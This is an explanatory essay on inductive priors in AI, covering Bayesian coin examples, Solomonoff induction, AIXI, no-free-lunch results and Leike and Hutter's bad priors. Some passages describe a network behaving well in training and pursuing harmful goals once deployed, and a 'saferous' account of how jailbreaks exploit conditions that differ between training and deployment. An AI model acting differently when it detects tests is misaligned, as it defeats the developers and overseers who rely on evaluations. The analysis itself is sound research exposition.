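# Inductive Priors in Advanced AI Systems: Justification, Transparency and Safety

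## What an inductive prior is and where AI systems have one

An inductive prior is the set of expectations a learner has before it sees its data. Statisticians write it as a probability distribution, which gives each hypothesis a weight so that the weights add up to one. AI systems need priors because data alone are never enough to establish what will happen in a case nobody has observed. A program that predicts or acts has to go beyond its data, and its prior helps determine how. The prior may make little difference when there is plenty of relevant data, but it can almost entirely determine what the program predicts or does when there is little or none.

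Bayes' rule describes how a prior and data combine. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, set it out for a coin whose chance of landing heads, θ, is unknown:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D)

Here p(θ) is the prior, the weight on each possible value of θ before the tosses. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the observed tosses D if θ were the true value. Multiplying the two and dividing by p(D) gives the posterior, p(θ | D), the weight on θ after the tosses. Dividing by p(D) only rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

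### Ten heads in ten tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads ten times out of ten. What is the chance of heads on the next toss?

Suppose a learner starts with a uniform prior on a coin's bias θ, giving equal weight to every value between 0 and 1. Its forecast probability of heads on the next toss is (1 + heads) / (2 + tosses). After ten heads in ten tosses, this is 11/12, or about 0.92. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) measures language models against this formula.

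Another learner gives equal weight to every possible sequence of tosses. Of the 2,048 sequences of eleven tosses, two begin with ten heads. One ends in heads and the other in tails, so after ten heads the learner gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, and it would do the same after a million heads.

A learner might also begin 99.9% sure that the coin is fair and 0.1% sure that it has two heads. A fair coin gives ten heads in a row with probability 1/1,024, while a two-headed coin always does. After ten heads, the posterior probability that the coin has two heads is therefore 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999/1,024), or about 0.51, and the chance that the next flip lands heads is 0.51 + 0.49 × 1/2, or about 0.75.

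| Prior | Chance of heads before any toss | After ten heads | After ten heads and then a tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bias equally likely | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Every sequence equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99.9% fair, 0.1% two-headed | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

All the learners in this table calculated correctly. They saw the same tosses and applied the same rule, and their forecasts before the first toss were practically identical. The assumptions "every bias equally likely" and "every sequence equally likely" are incompatible, although both sound like admissions of ignorance. A run of ten heads has a probability of 1/11 under equal weights on biases, but 1/1,024 under equal weights on sequences.

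Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. With enough tosses, a learner that starts from the uniform prior on biases will converge on 70%, but one that starts from the prior split between a fair and a two-headed coin will not. The split prior gives a 70% bias zero probability, and updating cannot raise a probability from zero. The first tail rules out the two-headed coin, so the learner's predicted probability of heads falls to 1/2 and stays there. A prior that excludes the true hypothesis in this way is misspecified, and more data will not correct it.

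Inductive bias, the broader notion, is whatever makes a learner extend its data to new cases in one way when other ways fit the data equally well, whether or not anyone has written down a probability. For example, a program might see a function return 0, 1 and 2 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2. Both "return n" and "return n + n(n − 1)(n − 2)" fit these data, but for the input 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. A program that fits only straight lines will answer 3, and that restriction is its inductive bias. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, treats the need for such restrictions as a basic lesson of machine learning and connects it to the no-free-lunch theorems. According to these theorems, no learner beats chance on average over all the ways the unseen data could be.

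### Explicit, implicit and learned priors

An AI system can have a prior in a distribution its designers wrote, in its architecture and training method, or in what it learned from earlier training.

The recommender system that Samanta and colleagues built as a test environment has an explicit prior. They fitted four types of film viewer to MovieLens, a public collection of ratings, and gave each type a starting weight and a table of the probability that it gives each film each star rating. When a new viewer's ratings come in, the reference calculation multiplies each type's starting weight by the probability of those ratings under that type, then rescales the results to sum to one. Anyone can read what this calculation assumes about a new viewer from the starting weights and tables. If there is a fifth type of real viewer, someone who thinks to look for it can also see that it is missing.

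Neural networks have no such table, but their designers' choices, such as the architecture and the algorithm that adjusts the weights, favour some functions over others. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from the fact that infinitely many functions can fit the same training set but differ on other inputs. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive biases, which the agenda attributes to the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the training data, how text is split into tokens, and other settings. Sterkenburg discusses work by Mingard and colleagues (2025) on small networks that compute functions of yes-or-no inputs. The researchers set the networks' parameters at random, before any training, and recorded which functions the networks computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. This preference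 is an implicit prior, which nobody had written down and researchers had to find by sampling.

A learned prior is one that a model acquires during pretraining. Gupta and colleagues gave open language models 50 variants of an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model they tested favoured heads. Models without instruction training generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing the models actual tosses worked much better than stating the bias. As few as three examples brought the forecasts noticeably closer to the true bias, though a hundred did not close the gap entirely. The researchers attributed most of the remaining error to poor priors and considered the updating itself broadly sound.

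Samanta and colleagues found more trouble with updating. In their coin task, smaller models adjusted their estimates too little as tosses came in, and larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Both teams used open models of modest size, the largest with 70 billion parameters, so their numbers are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026. The method still carries over, as does the finding that a pretrained model can start a coin task with a preference nobody chose.

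The boundaries between these kinds of prior are not sharp. Some of the models Gupta and colleagues tested had no single token for "tails" and split it into two, so the tokenizer, which is part of the machinery, already reflected how often the word appeared in text. A prior is also always relative to some batch of data, and the posterior from one stage of learning is the prior for the next. Fine-tuning starts from what a model has learned by the end of pretraining, and the model processes a user's first message using what it has learned by the end of fine-tuning.

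### Short programs as a prior

Much of the theoretical work on AI and priors concerns one explicit prior, which no one can compute. It is based on Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and uses computer programs to define "simple" precisely.

The starting point is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on are all the functions that programs can compute, then a universal machine U takes the number of a program and an input, and does what that program would do:

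U(i, x) = φᵢ(x)

There are infinitely many universal machines, much as there are many programming languages. Once somebody has fixed one, every program p is a string of bits, and its length |p| is the number of bits in it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that makes the machine output x:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

A string of a million zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A million bits from fair coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because the shortest way to specify them is to list them.

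Ray Solomonoff turned this into a prior in 1964, and Leonid Levin made the mathematics rigorous a few years later. Every program gets the weight 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit halves it. The weight of a sequence x is the total over all programs whose output begins with x, counting a program only up to the point where it has produced x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over programs p whose output begins with x

The weight 2^(−|p|) is the chance that random bits from a fair coin, fed to the machine, spell out p. To predict the next flip, the learner divides the weight of each possible continuation by the weight of the sequence so far, so its forecast for heads is M(x followed by heads) / M(x).

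To apply the prior to the ten heads, consider just two programs. The first has a short instruction to copy out whatever bits come after it, which makes it equivalent to a fair coin. It needs ten further bits to produce ten heads, and these reduce its weight by a factor of 1,024. The second prints heads forever. Suppose it is ten bits longer than the bare copying instruction. It then starts with 1/1,024 of the copier's weight, and after ten heads the two weights are equal. The forecast probability of another head is 3/4, almost exactly that of the learner who began with a 0.1% suspicion of a two-headed coin. The full prior also includes every other program, but the same principle holds. Ten extra bits of program length lower a hypothesis's weight relative to the fair coin by about as much as ten tosses in its favour raise it.

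The result depends on which universal machine is used. On a different one, the all-heads program might be two bits longer than the copier, or forty. Sterkenburg explains that the standard reassurance is the invariance theorem, under which switching between two fixed machines changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant. But he also points out that for a given string, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference arbitrarily large.

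Marcus Hutter extended the scheme in 2000 from predicting to acting. His idealised agent, AIXI, takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs q that could be producing those observations and rewards in response to its actions. AIXI follows the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that does best on average across all the programs still consistent with its history:

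choose π to maximise Σ 2^(−|q|) · R(π, q)

where R(π, q) is the total reward that policy π would collect from environment q up to some fixed horizon. The prior does heavier work here than in prediction. AIXI's actions help to determine which data it sees next, so a poor prior can steer it away from the very evidence that would correct it.

### How priors became a safety question

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a "component list" of design choices for an AI that would act on its own: goal content, decision theory, epistemology and ratification (human review of the AI's plans). Priors come under epistemology, along with anthropic principles, which are rules for reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer. Bostrom thought an AI with sound fundamentals could repair its other components, so designers did not have to get every one perfect. It is harder to say whether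 an AI could repair its prior, because it would have to rely on beliefs that the prior had given it.

In the same year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a technical agenda that made priors a research problem. Soares and Fallenstein ask what it would mean for an agent to perform well in reality. Answering this requires a set of possible worlds, a probability distribution over them and a way of scoring the agent. Solomonoff had supplied all three for a simplified case, in which the world can be any computable environment, simpler environments are more probable, and the agent is scored on predicting the next bit. But his predictor observes the world from outside, while a real machine is part of the world it studies, so Soares and Fallenstein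 ask what would count as a simplicity prior over worlds that contain the agent.

Soares and Fallenstein use an analogy with chess to justify studying ideals that no computer can run. Claude Shannon described perfect play in terms of a tree of moves far too large to search, and that description lets programmers say what a practical chess heuristic approximates. The analogy is weak in one respect, because the rules of chess determine what perfect play is, whereas nothing comparable determines the right prior. On that point Soares and Fallenstein offer only one sentence, which says that the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is generally correct.

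The topic spread to the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which borrowed heavily from MIRI's agenda and has entries for "Realistic-Prior Design" and "World-Embedded Solomonoff Induction". MIRI moved on to other research after 2017 and put policy and communications first in its 2024 strategy update. By then people were worried about neural networks, whose priors no one had written. The worst case in AISI's agenda is a network whose inductive biases lead it to behave as its developers want throughout training and to pursue harmful goals once deployed. Both the harmless function and the harmful one fit the training data. The older programme survives in that agenda as the open problem of finding a simplicity prior that real hardware could use.

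### Justification and transparency

People who ask whether an AI system has a good prior may be asking what the prior is or why they should accept it. In the coin example, a prior of 99.9% fair and 0.1% two-headed can be stated in full, so it is completely transparent, but that doesn't justify the 0.1%. With 1% on the two-headed coin, the forecast probability of heads after ten heads in a row is 0.96, and with 0.01% it is 0.55. The tosses can't be used to choose between these priors, because the choice is made before the tosses. A justification would have to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how many two-headed coins are in circulation, and that knowledge rests on earlier observations and an earlier prior.

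Even identifying a language model's prior is difficult. A single answer is not enough, because very different priors can all give heads a probability of one half before the first toss, as the table shows, and their predictions differ only once evidence arrives. Samanta and colleagues ran into the same problem when they could not recover a model's full distribution of beliefs about the coin from its probability for the next toss. The coin example has only one unknown quantity, but when the question is what a user wants or whether an instruction still applies, nobody has a list of the hypotheses to which a large model might be assigning probability.

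Sterkenburg describes the mainstream Bayesian view, in which rationality requires a learner's beliefs to be coherent and to follow the evidence but does not determine its initial beliefs, so the prior is "strictly unjustified". He concludes that if nobody can prove a learner's assumptions right, it becomes more important to know what they are and for which kinds of data they are likely to fail.

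## Can any prior be justified?

Anyone who defends a prior by its past success is already relying on induction, the practice of projecting past patterns into the future. David Hume pointed out this circularity in the eighteenth century, and Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, calls the appeal to past success the naive reply for that reason. Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem in 1955. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but people who project "green" will disagree with those who project "grue" about the first new emerald examined after that date. A learner therefore has to choose the respects in which the future will resemble the past, and according to *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), induction cannot justify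 that choice either.

### Counting the functions that fit

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) turns Hume's point into a short counting argument. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. A learner has seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict its value at 0.

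Sixteen inputs remain unseen and each could have any of 19 outputs, so 19^16 functions fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. To count the ones that return a particular answer at 0, fix that answer and let the other fifteen inputs vary. There are 19^15 of them, about 15 quintillion, and the number is the same for every answer from 0 to 18. In general, with n inputs, k outputs and m observations:

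functions that fit the data = k^(n−m)

functions that fit the data and return y at a given new input = k^(n−m−1), for every y

This is the simplest form of the no-free-lunch theorem. A learner that gives all functions equal weight will still give each possible answer at 0 a probability of 1/19, as it did before it saw any data. The coin learner that gave every sequence of tosses equal weight stayed at 1/2 for the same reason.

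The three observations fit a function that returns whatever it receives, so most people would predict that 0 gives 0. They also fit x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, which gives 9. Standard advice in learning theory is to work with a small class of hypotheses, since a large class will contain something that fits by accident. This seems to favour the line, because there are only 361 straight lines here, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the cubic also belongs to a class of exactly 361 functions, formed by fixing its first two coefficients and leaving the other two free. That class looks contrived only to someone who already finds straight lines natural. A preference for low-degree polynomials also does badly on other functions that people would call simple, such as one that returns 0 for every input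 below 10 and 10 for the rest.

Testing on held-out data does not help. If a learner picks at random among the functions that fit its training data, and redraws until one also fits the held-out data, that function's outputs everywhere else will still be random.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, object that such theorems treat all observations as equally possible, while our world is full of structure that a learner can exploit. This objection is fair against anyone who thinks the equal weights describe the world, but it does not justify a prior, because people know about the world's structure from experience, and the counting argument applies to experience as well.

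### Why a good track record is not enough

Suppose the learner faces a long series of these problems and, generously, we let it see the whole function after each one. If all of the first thousand functions are straight lines, is its preference for lines now justified?

There are 19^19 possible functions, or about 2 × 10^24. If we number them, the series of problems becomes a single large function that takes a position in the series and returns the number of the function found there. The learner has seen a thousand values of this large function and has to predict the next, which is the original problem with bigger numbers. If m of the N problems are over, k^((N−m)n) series are still possible, and k^((N−m−1)n) of those have any given function in the next position, so a given line comes next in no more of them than any other function does. Ebtekar and colleagues call this result meta-no-free-lunch.

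They also apply it to evolution, since one might hope that natural selection has given living things good priors. In their toy model, an infinite population of creatures is born with every possible function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, all equally common. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After three days, with inputs 4, 8 and 11, the survivors all get those three right, but a new input on the fourth day kills 18 out of 19 of them. Selection in this model is mathematically equivalent to Bayesian updating with the first generation as the prior, so it cannot produce a bias that the first generation lacked.

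Real evolution was presumably biased toward simple circuits from the start, because molecules form them more readily than complicated ones. That may well explain why animals expect simple patterns, but it can't justify the expectation, since the evidence about molecules is itself inductive. A formal procedure for choosing good assumptions has a similar problem. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* argues that any such procedure makes assumptions of its own, which need to be justified in turn.

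### Conditional justification

Subjective Bayesians accept all this. They hold that rationality leaves the choice of prior open, a view Sterkenburg traces to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, any justification for a learner's conclusions is conditional on its prior. Sterkenburg notes that the view has critics, including de Canson, who in 2025 questioned whether a conditional justification of induction succeeds.

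Bayesians can prove only that a learner will do well if its prior is suitable. For example, if a prior gives some weight to every hypothesis on a list, and one of those hypotheses is true, the learner's forecasts will converge on the true probabilities with probability one. There is no such guarantee for a misspecified prior, which gives no weight to the true hypothesis.

In the long run, evidence removes the effect of differing priors among learners who agree about what is possible. Bayesians sometimes appeal to this, but it gives little reassurance when the amount of data is fixed, because for any finite set of observations, some priors are strong enough to outweigh it.

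### The case for a universal prior

Advocates of the Solomonoff prior think they can do better, because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis and so seems to need no restrictive assumption beyond computability. Rathmanner and Hutter regard it as proof that general learning is possible if the learner assumes only that the environment has some structure.

Their best support is a theorem that assumes nothing about how the data arise. It measures a predictor ν by its log loss on a sequence x:

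L(ν, x) = −log₂ ν(x)

where ν(x) is the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence. A predictor that always answers 1/2 loses one bit per toss, and a predictor that is certain and right loses nothing. Now take a list of predictors ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, give each a prior weight wᵢ, and form the mixture:

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, and ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ νᵢ(x). Taking logarithms gives the bound:

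L(ξ, x) − L(νᵢ, x) = log₂ (νᵢ(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ log₂ (1 / wᵢ) = −log₂ wᵢ

The left side is the mixture's regret, its extra loss compared with predictor i. The bound holds on every sequence, even if an adversary picks the data.

For example, the learner who gave a two-headed coin a prior weight of 0.1% has a regret of at most −log₂ 0.001, or 9.97 bits, against a predictor that always expects heads. After ten heads in a row, the learner has lost 8.98 bits and the other predictor has lost none. After a million heads, the learner's total loss is still only 9.97 bits.

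For the Solomonoff prior, the list contains every program, and weighting each program p by about 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits, limits the regret against it to about |p| bits. A 1,000-bit program that predicts the data perfectly can therefore outperform the Solomonoff learner by at most about 1,000 bits in total, or an average of a thousandth of a bit per step over a million steps.

There remains the choice of universal machine, and for this the advocates rely on the invariance theorem. Let U and V be two universal machines. U can run any program written for V if it first reads an interpreter, and the interpreter has some fixed length c. A shortest program for x on V therefore yields a program for x on U that is only c bits longer:

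K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The same argument works in the other direction with another constant. It also applies to the priors, where a fixed number of bits becomes a fixed factor. There are positive constants a and b, the same for every x, such that:

a · M_V(x) ≤ M_U(x) ≤ b · M_V(x)

*Realism about the external world* (2026) sets out the usual defence, which is that theorists prove only results that hold for every universal machine, so the theory's predictions are the ones all the machines share. For instance, after a run of n ones, the probability of another one approaches 1 as n grows.

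### The choice of machine

That example applies only in the limit. After ten ones, or any other fixed number, different machines give different predictions. A 100-bit interpreter is short for real software, yet it allows two priors to differ by a factor of 2^100. Ebtekar and colleagues favour the approach but concede that, for sequences of any given length, one can get any distribution by choosing a suitable machine. On some machine, therefore, the Solomonoff prior predicts that emeralds are grue.

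A natural response is to average over machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that a mixture over all universal machines belongs to the same class of priors as before. Someone still has to choose how much weight each machine gets.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam, criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction, showed that two reasonable demands on a universal predictor conflict. It should eventually learn every pattern that a computer could generate, and a computer should be able to run it. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. If such a predictor existed, we could use it to build a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less, given the bits so far. The predictor is computable, so the sequence is too. But the predictor never gives the correct next bit more than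 an even chance, so it never learns the pattern. Its logarithmic loss is at least one bit per step, while the program that generates the sequence would have no loss.

Putnam's recipe defeats the coin learner that starts with equal weight on every bias. The learner's first forecast for heads is 1/2, so the recipe chooses heads. The forecast then rises to 2/3, so the recipe chooses tails. That returns the forecast to 1/2, so the recipe chooses heads again, and the sequence alternates forever. The learner never detects this obvious pattern. Its designer could add alternation to the prior, but the recipe would then produce another sequence that defeats the improved learner.

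Every AI system that runs on a computer is a computable predictor, so none can learn all computable patterns. The Solomonoff prior is exempt from this limit only because no computer can calculate it. A program can approximate M(x) from below by running all possible programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that outputs x. But a forecast is a ratio of two such numbers, so estimates of it can rise or fall. They eventually converge, but nobody can tell when they are close to the true value.

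Sterkenburg concludes that it doesn't help for a user to stop at some point and take the current estimate. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's proof applies to it, and without such a rule nobody can program the procedure.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that the Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of machine and that nobody can compute it. Advocates reply that the priors for different machines converge as data come in, and that one can compute approximations. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that advocates cannot give both replies. As Sterkenburg reports the argument, two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions, even when a computable process generates the data.

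Sterkenburg shows that any computable method counts as an approximation to the Solomonoff prior for some choice of universal machine and limits on computation. That includes the coin learner that gives equal weight to every bias and the one that considers only fair and two-headed coins. On a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the first learner's predicted probability of heads approaches 0.7, while the second's settles permanently at 0.5.

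A machine's behaviour depends on the numbers it computes, so it seems hard to defend the view that the system really believes the uncomputable prior and uses the approximation only to calculate with it.

### Does it support Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg thinks the mathematics of the Solomonoff prior does not explain why learners should prefer simple hypotheses, although many people value the prior because it appears to. The proof that the learner succeeds on every computable pattern requires only that every hypothesis on the list has some positive weight, whether or not short programs get more weight than long ones. The connection between probability and program length is also no longer apparent when the same class of priors is described in other ways, either by replacing the fair coin tosses that spell out random programs with a very different random source or by writing the priors directly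 as weighted mixtures.

The weights in a prior add up to one, so at most 1,024 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,024 or more. A prior over infinitely many hypotheses must therefore favour a few of them heavily. The regret bound is tighter for those few, so a learner will learn faster when one of them is true. But this is no reason to favour the hypotheses that are short in a particular programming language. Any prior favours "simple" hypotheses under a code that gives short names to the hypotheses that prior makes probable.

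Sterkenburg is equally doubtful about using the Solomonoff prior as an ideal for engineers to approximate. Engineers who try to approximate it still don't know which universal machine to use or which approximations are better in the short term, and every approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. He thinks little advice remains beyond including as many hypotheses as possible.

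### From simple programs to accessible ones

Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that simplicity looks like "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have", and they propose replacing it with accessibility, an idea from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz.

Schurz was repairing an older argument by Hans Reichenbach, who had given up on proving that induction works and hoped to show that it would succeed if any method did. But some other method, perhaps a clairvoyant's, might succeed where induction fails. Schurz therefore applies induction to the methods themselves. His learner tracks how well a pool of candidate methods has predicted and bases its own forecasts on theirs, so a clairvoyant with a good record would soon influence it. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz counts a method as accessible to anyone who can get its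 predictions, whether or not they understand how it works. Methods that nobody can consult don't matter to the argument, because nobody could have used them instead.

Ebtekar and colleagues build this into the Solomonoff prior. They give the universal machine an extra tape, q, that holds all the information the learner has, such as its files, its software and a copy of the web. They call this the learner's information vantage point. Program length now depends on what is on the tape. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a program that can fetch the play from the web needs only a short command. The new prior is:

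M^q(x) = the probability that random bits, run as a program with access to q, give output that begins with x

Let μ_p be a rival predictor with code p. Their main theorem bounds the regret against it, up to a constant c that depends only on the reference machine:

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c

MI^q(p : x) = log₂ (M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x))

The second line defines the information about the data that the rival's code p contains beyond what is in q. It measures how much better the learner would have predicted x if its tape had contained p as well as q. A learner that has both p and q could run p, so M^(p,q)(x) is at least a fixed fraction of μ_p(x). Replacing μ_p(x) with M^(p,q)(x) in the formula for regret proves the bound.

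This improves on the older bound, in which the regret could be as large as the length of the rival's program. If a rival contained a huge store of random digits unrelated to the data, its program would be very long, but it would hold almost no information about x, so its possible advantage would also be close to zero.

A second theorem shows that nobody can invent a much better predictor without bringing in new information about the data. If a short program r generates a rival's code from q and any number of random bits, the rival's expected information about x is at most about the length of r. In the example with 19 inputs, it is easy to write a program that settles on "return x" after the first observation, but a program that settled on the cubic that early would have to contain about as much information as the remaining observations.

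### What the reply establishes

The result is an advance because the choice of prior now depends largely on what the learner has available, which is a matter of fact, rather than on a bare judgement about which programs are simple. But Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure the relativised prior will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative would do substantially better. If the next function in the series were equally likely to be any of the 2 × 10^24 possible functions, that guarantee would hold even though every forecast would be worthless.

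It also rests on several assumptions. It still needs a reference machine, and when the information in q is finite, M^q is the ordinary Solomonoff prior on a different machine. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest a machine everybody could agree on, with short interpreters for the languages people use. This is sensible, but agreement about which languages are natural is the kind of thing Goodman asked people to justify. They also assume that physical processes are computable, so that a human designer counts as a program working from available information.

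The notion of accessibility has changed from Schurz's, in which the learner can consult the methods in its pool today. Ebtekar and colleagues ignore running time, and they remark that with unlimited computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Nobody can run M^q, so it is not accessible in Schurz's sense. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that every predictor that can be run can suffer unlimited regret relative to another that takes about as long to compute.

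The vantage point also doesn't settle how a learner should use its information. Suppose a learner has seen a long run of zeros. If it treats them as the start of the sequence it is predicting, its probability for a one falls towards zero as the run gets longer. If it puts them on the tape and starts afresh, its probability for a one stays above some fixed level however long the run was, because it now competes with predictors that only need to be right about the new episode. Both learners satisfy the theorem. Starting afresh protects each episode separately, while keeping a continuous history gives a better total across episodes, so the choice depends on which of these one wants.

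A more serious restriction for AI is that the theorem covers only log loss, where an unsure predictor can hedge. If the predictor must instead name the next bit and is scored by its number of mistakes, a version of Putnam's sequence makes it wrong every time, while either "always predict 0" or "always predict 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, but they have no general bound for this case. Systems that act often can't hedge either, because they must choose a single action.

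Their safety example shows how much the theory leaves open. A response is "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise, where the condition holds throughout training but not at deployment. Training on safe responses is therefore also training on saferous ones. They suggest that most jailbreaks, the prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, work by introducing a condition of this kind. In Bayesian terms, the safe and saferous hypotheses fit every training example equally well, so training never changes their relative weight. If describing the condition takes ten extra bits, the saferous hypothesis has 1/1,024 of the safe one's weight both before and after training. A learner that can easily tell tests from real use might need fewer bits, which would give the saferous hypothesis more weight.

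### Justifications that remain

Nobody has justified a prior without making assumptions, and the counting argument gives good reason to think nobody will. Developers can still defend a prior in more modest ways.

A prior can be defended conditionally, by stating what it assumes and why that assumption suits the job. For example, a film recommender's prior that there are four types of viewer is defensible if new viewers resemble the people whose ratings produced the types. The defence is only as good as the evidence that this condition holds, but other people can examine that evidence and disagree with it.

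Defending a prior by comparison requires a specified list of rivals. If a mixture gives equal weight to 1,000 predictors, the regret bound guarantees that it will lose at most 10 bits more than the best of them on any sequence. Unlike the Solomonoff prior, a computer can run this mixture if it can run the predictors, but the bound doesn't ensure good predictions if all 1,000 are bad.

Schurz offers the pragmatic defence of induction. A learner that follows the methods with the best track records loses little if no available method works, and benefits if one does. Ordinary induction has the best record so far, so the learner has a reason to keep using it. This is consistent with the meta-no-free-lunch result, because neither the learner nor any method it could have followed does better than chance when averaged over all possible futures.

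All these defences are easier to make for a system that only predicts than for an agent. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that any policy can count as optimal on some universal machine.

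## Proofs that a bad prior can fix an agent's conduct

A predictor observes the outcome even when its forecast was wrong. If it gives heads a probability of 1% and the coin lands heads, that result still goes into its data. An agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, and those actions depend partly on its prior. If the prior makes an action look bad enough, the agent will never take it or get the data that would show the prior to be wrong.

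Even a sensible prior can have this effect. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example that amounts to a choice between two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 1/2. Button B either gives 0 forever or switches permanently from 0 to 1 at some unknown step. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to B never switching and spreads the rest over the possible switching steps, with less on later ones. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

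On a scale where 1 means full reward forever, trying B once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent experiments early on. But suppose it tries B at step 100 and gets nothing. Its probability for "forever" is now 102/103, and the value of another try is at most:

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

The 0.45 is what the agent gets if B never gives a reward and the agent goes back to A after one wasted step. Since A is worth 0.5 for certain, the agent never presses B again, and it learns nothing about B by pressing A. If B starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will get half the reward it could have had from then on.

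That agent was unlucky, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a universal prior can do far more damage. They study AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. They write ξ for its weighted mixture of all computable environments, and they call a prior universal if it gives every one of them positive weight. A universal mixture therefore stays universal if someone adds extra weight to a single computable environment and scales the rest down. Both of their bad priors meet this definition.

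### The indifference prior

Suppose AIXI cares only about its first m steps and has two possible actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter start from an ordinary universal machine U and build another, U′. The new machine treats the first m bits of any program as a key, s, and runs the rest of the program, p, on U. Wherever the key has a 1, it flips the agent's action before passing it on:

U′(sp, a) = U(p, a xor s)

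All keys have the same length, so they all have the same weight. With a lifetime of two steps there are four of them, and the environment receives these inputs:

| Agent's actions | Key 00 | Key 01 | Key 10 | Key 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 01 | 01 | 00 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 00 | 01 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 |

Every row contains the same four inputs, so the agent expects the same reward whatever it does, and every policy is optimal. Experience doesn't help, because each step uses a new bit of the key and earlier steps give no information about that bit. AIXI's actions then depend entirely on its rule for breaking ties.

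This machine is odd because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and its builder has to know the agent's lifetime in advance. If the agent runs longer than that, the theorem no longer applies.

### The dogmatic prior

The other construction works for long-lived agents too. Choose any computable policy π, however foolish, to serve as the dogma. Then define a "hell" environment, ν, that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν pays a reward of 0 and goes on paying 0 forever. For some small positive number ε, the new mixture is:

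ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

These weights add up to less than one, which Leike and Hutter's definition allows. Rescaled to sum to one, they are 1/(1 + ε) on hell and ε/(1 + ε) on the ordinary mixture.

Let h be any history in which the agent has always followed π. Hell and the ordinary mixture give h the same probability, so ν(h) = ξ(h), and Bayes' rule gives:

weight on hell after h = ½ ν(h) / (½ ν(h) + (ε/2) ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

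This is the weight hell had at the start, because the two make the same predictions until the agent disobeys.

With ε = 0.01, the weight on hell is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, and stays there while the agent conforms. If the agent disobeys, it expects nothing from hell and at most 1 from the ordinary mixture:

value of disobeying ≤ 0.9901 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099

The agent therefore follows π as long as it values π above 0.01, even if another action would actually bring the highest possible reward forever. It might deviate from π only when it expects almost no reward from following it, since it then has little to lose.

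In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets one bit in three right. AIXI then does worse than random guessing. When AIXI chooses among slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep it forever at any machine with a positive average payout.

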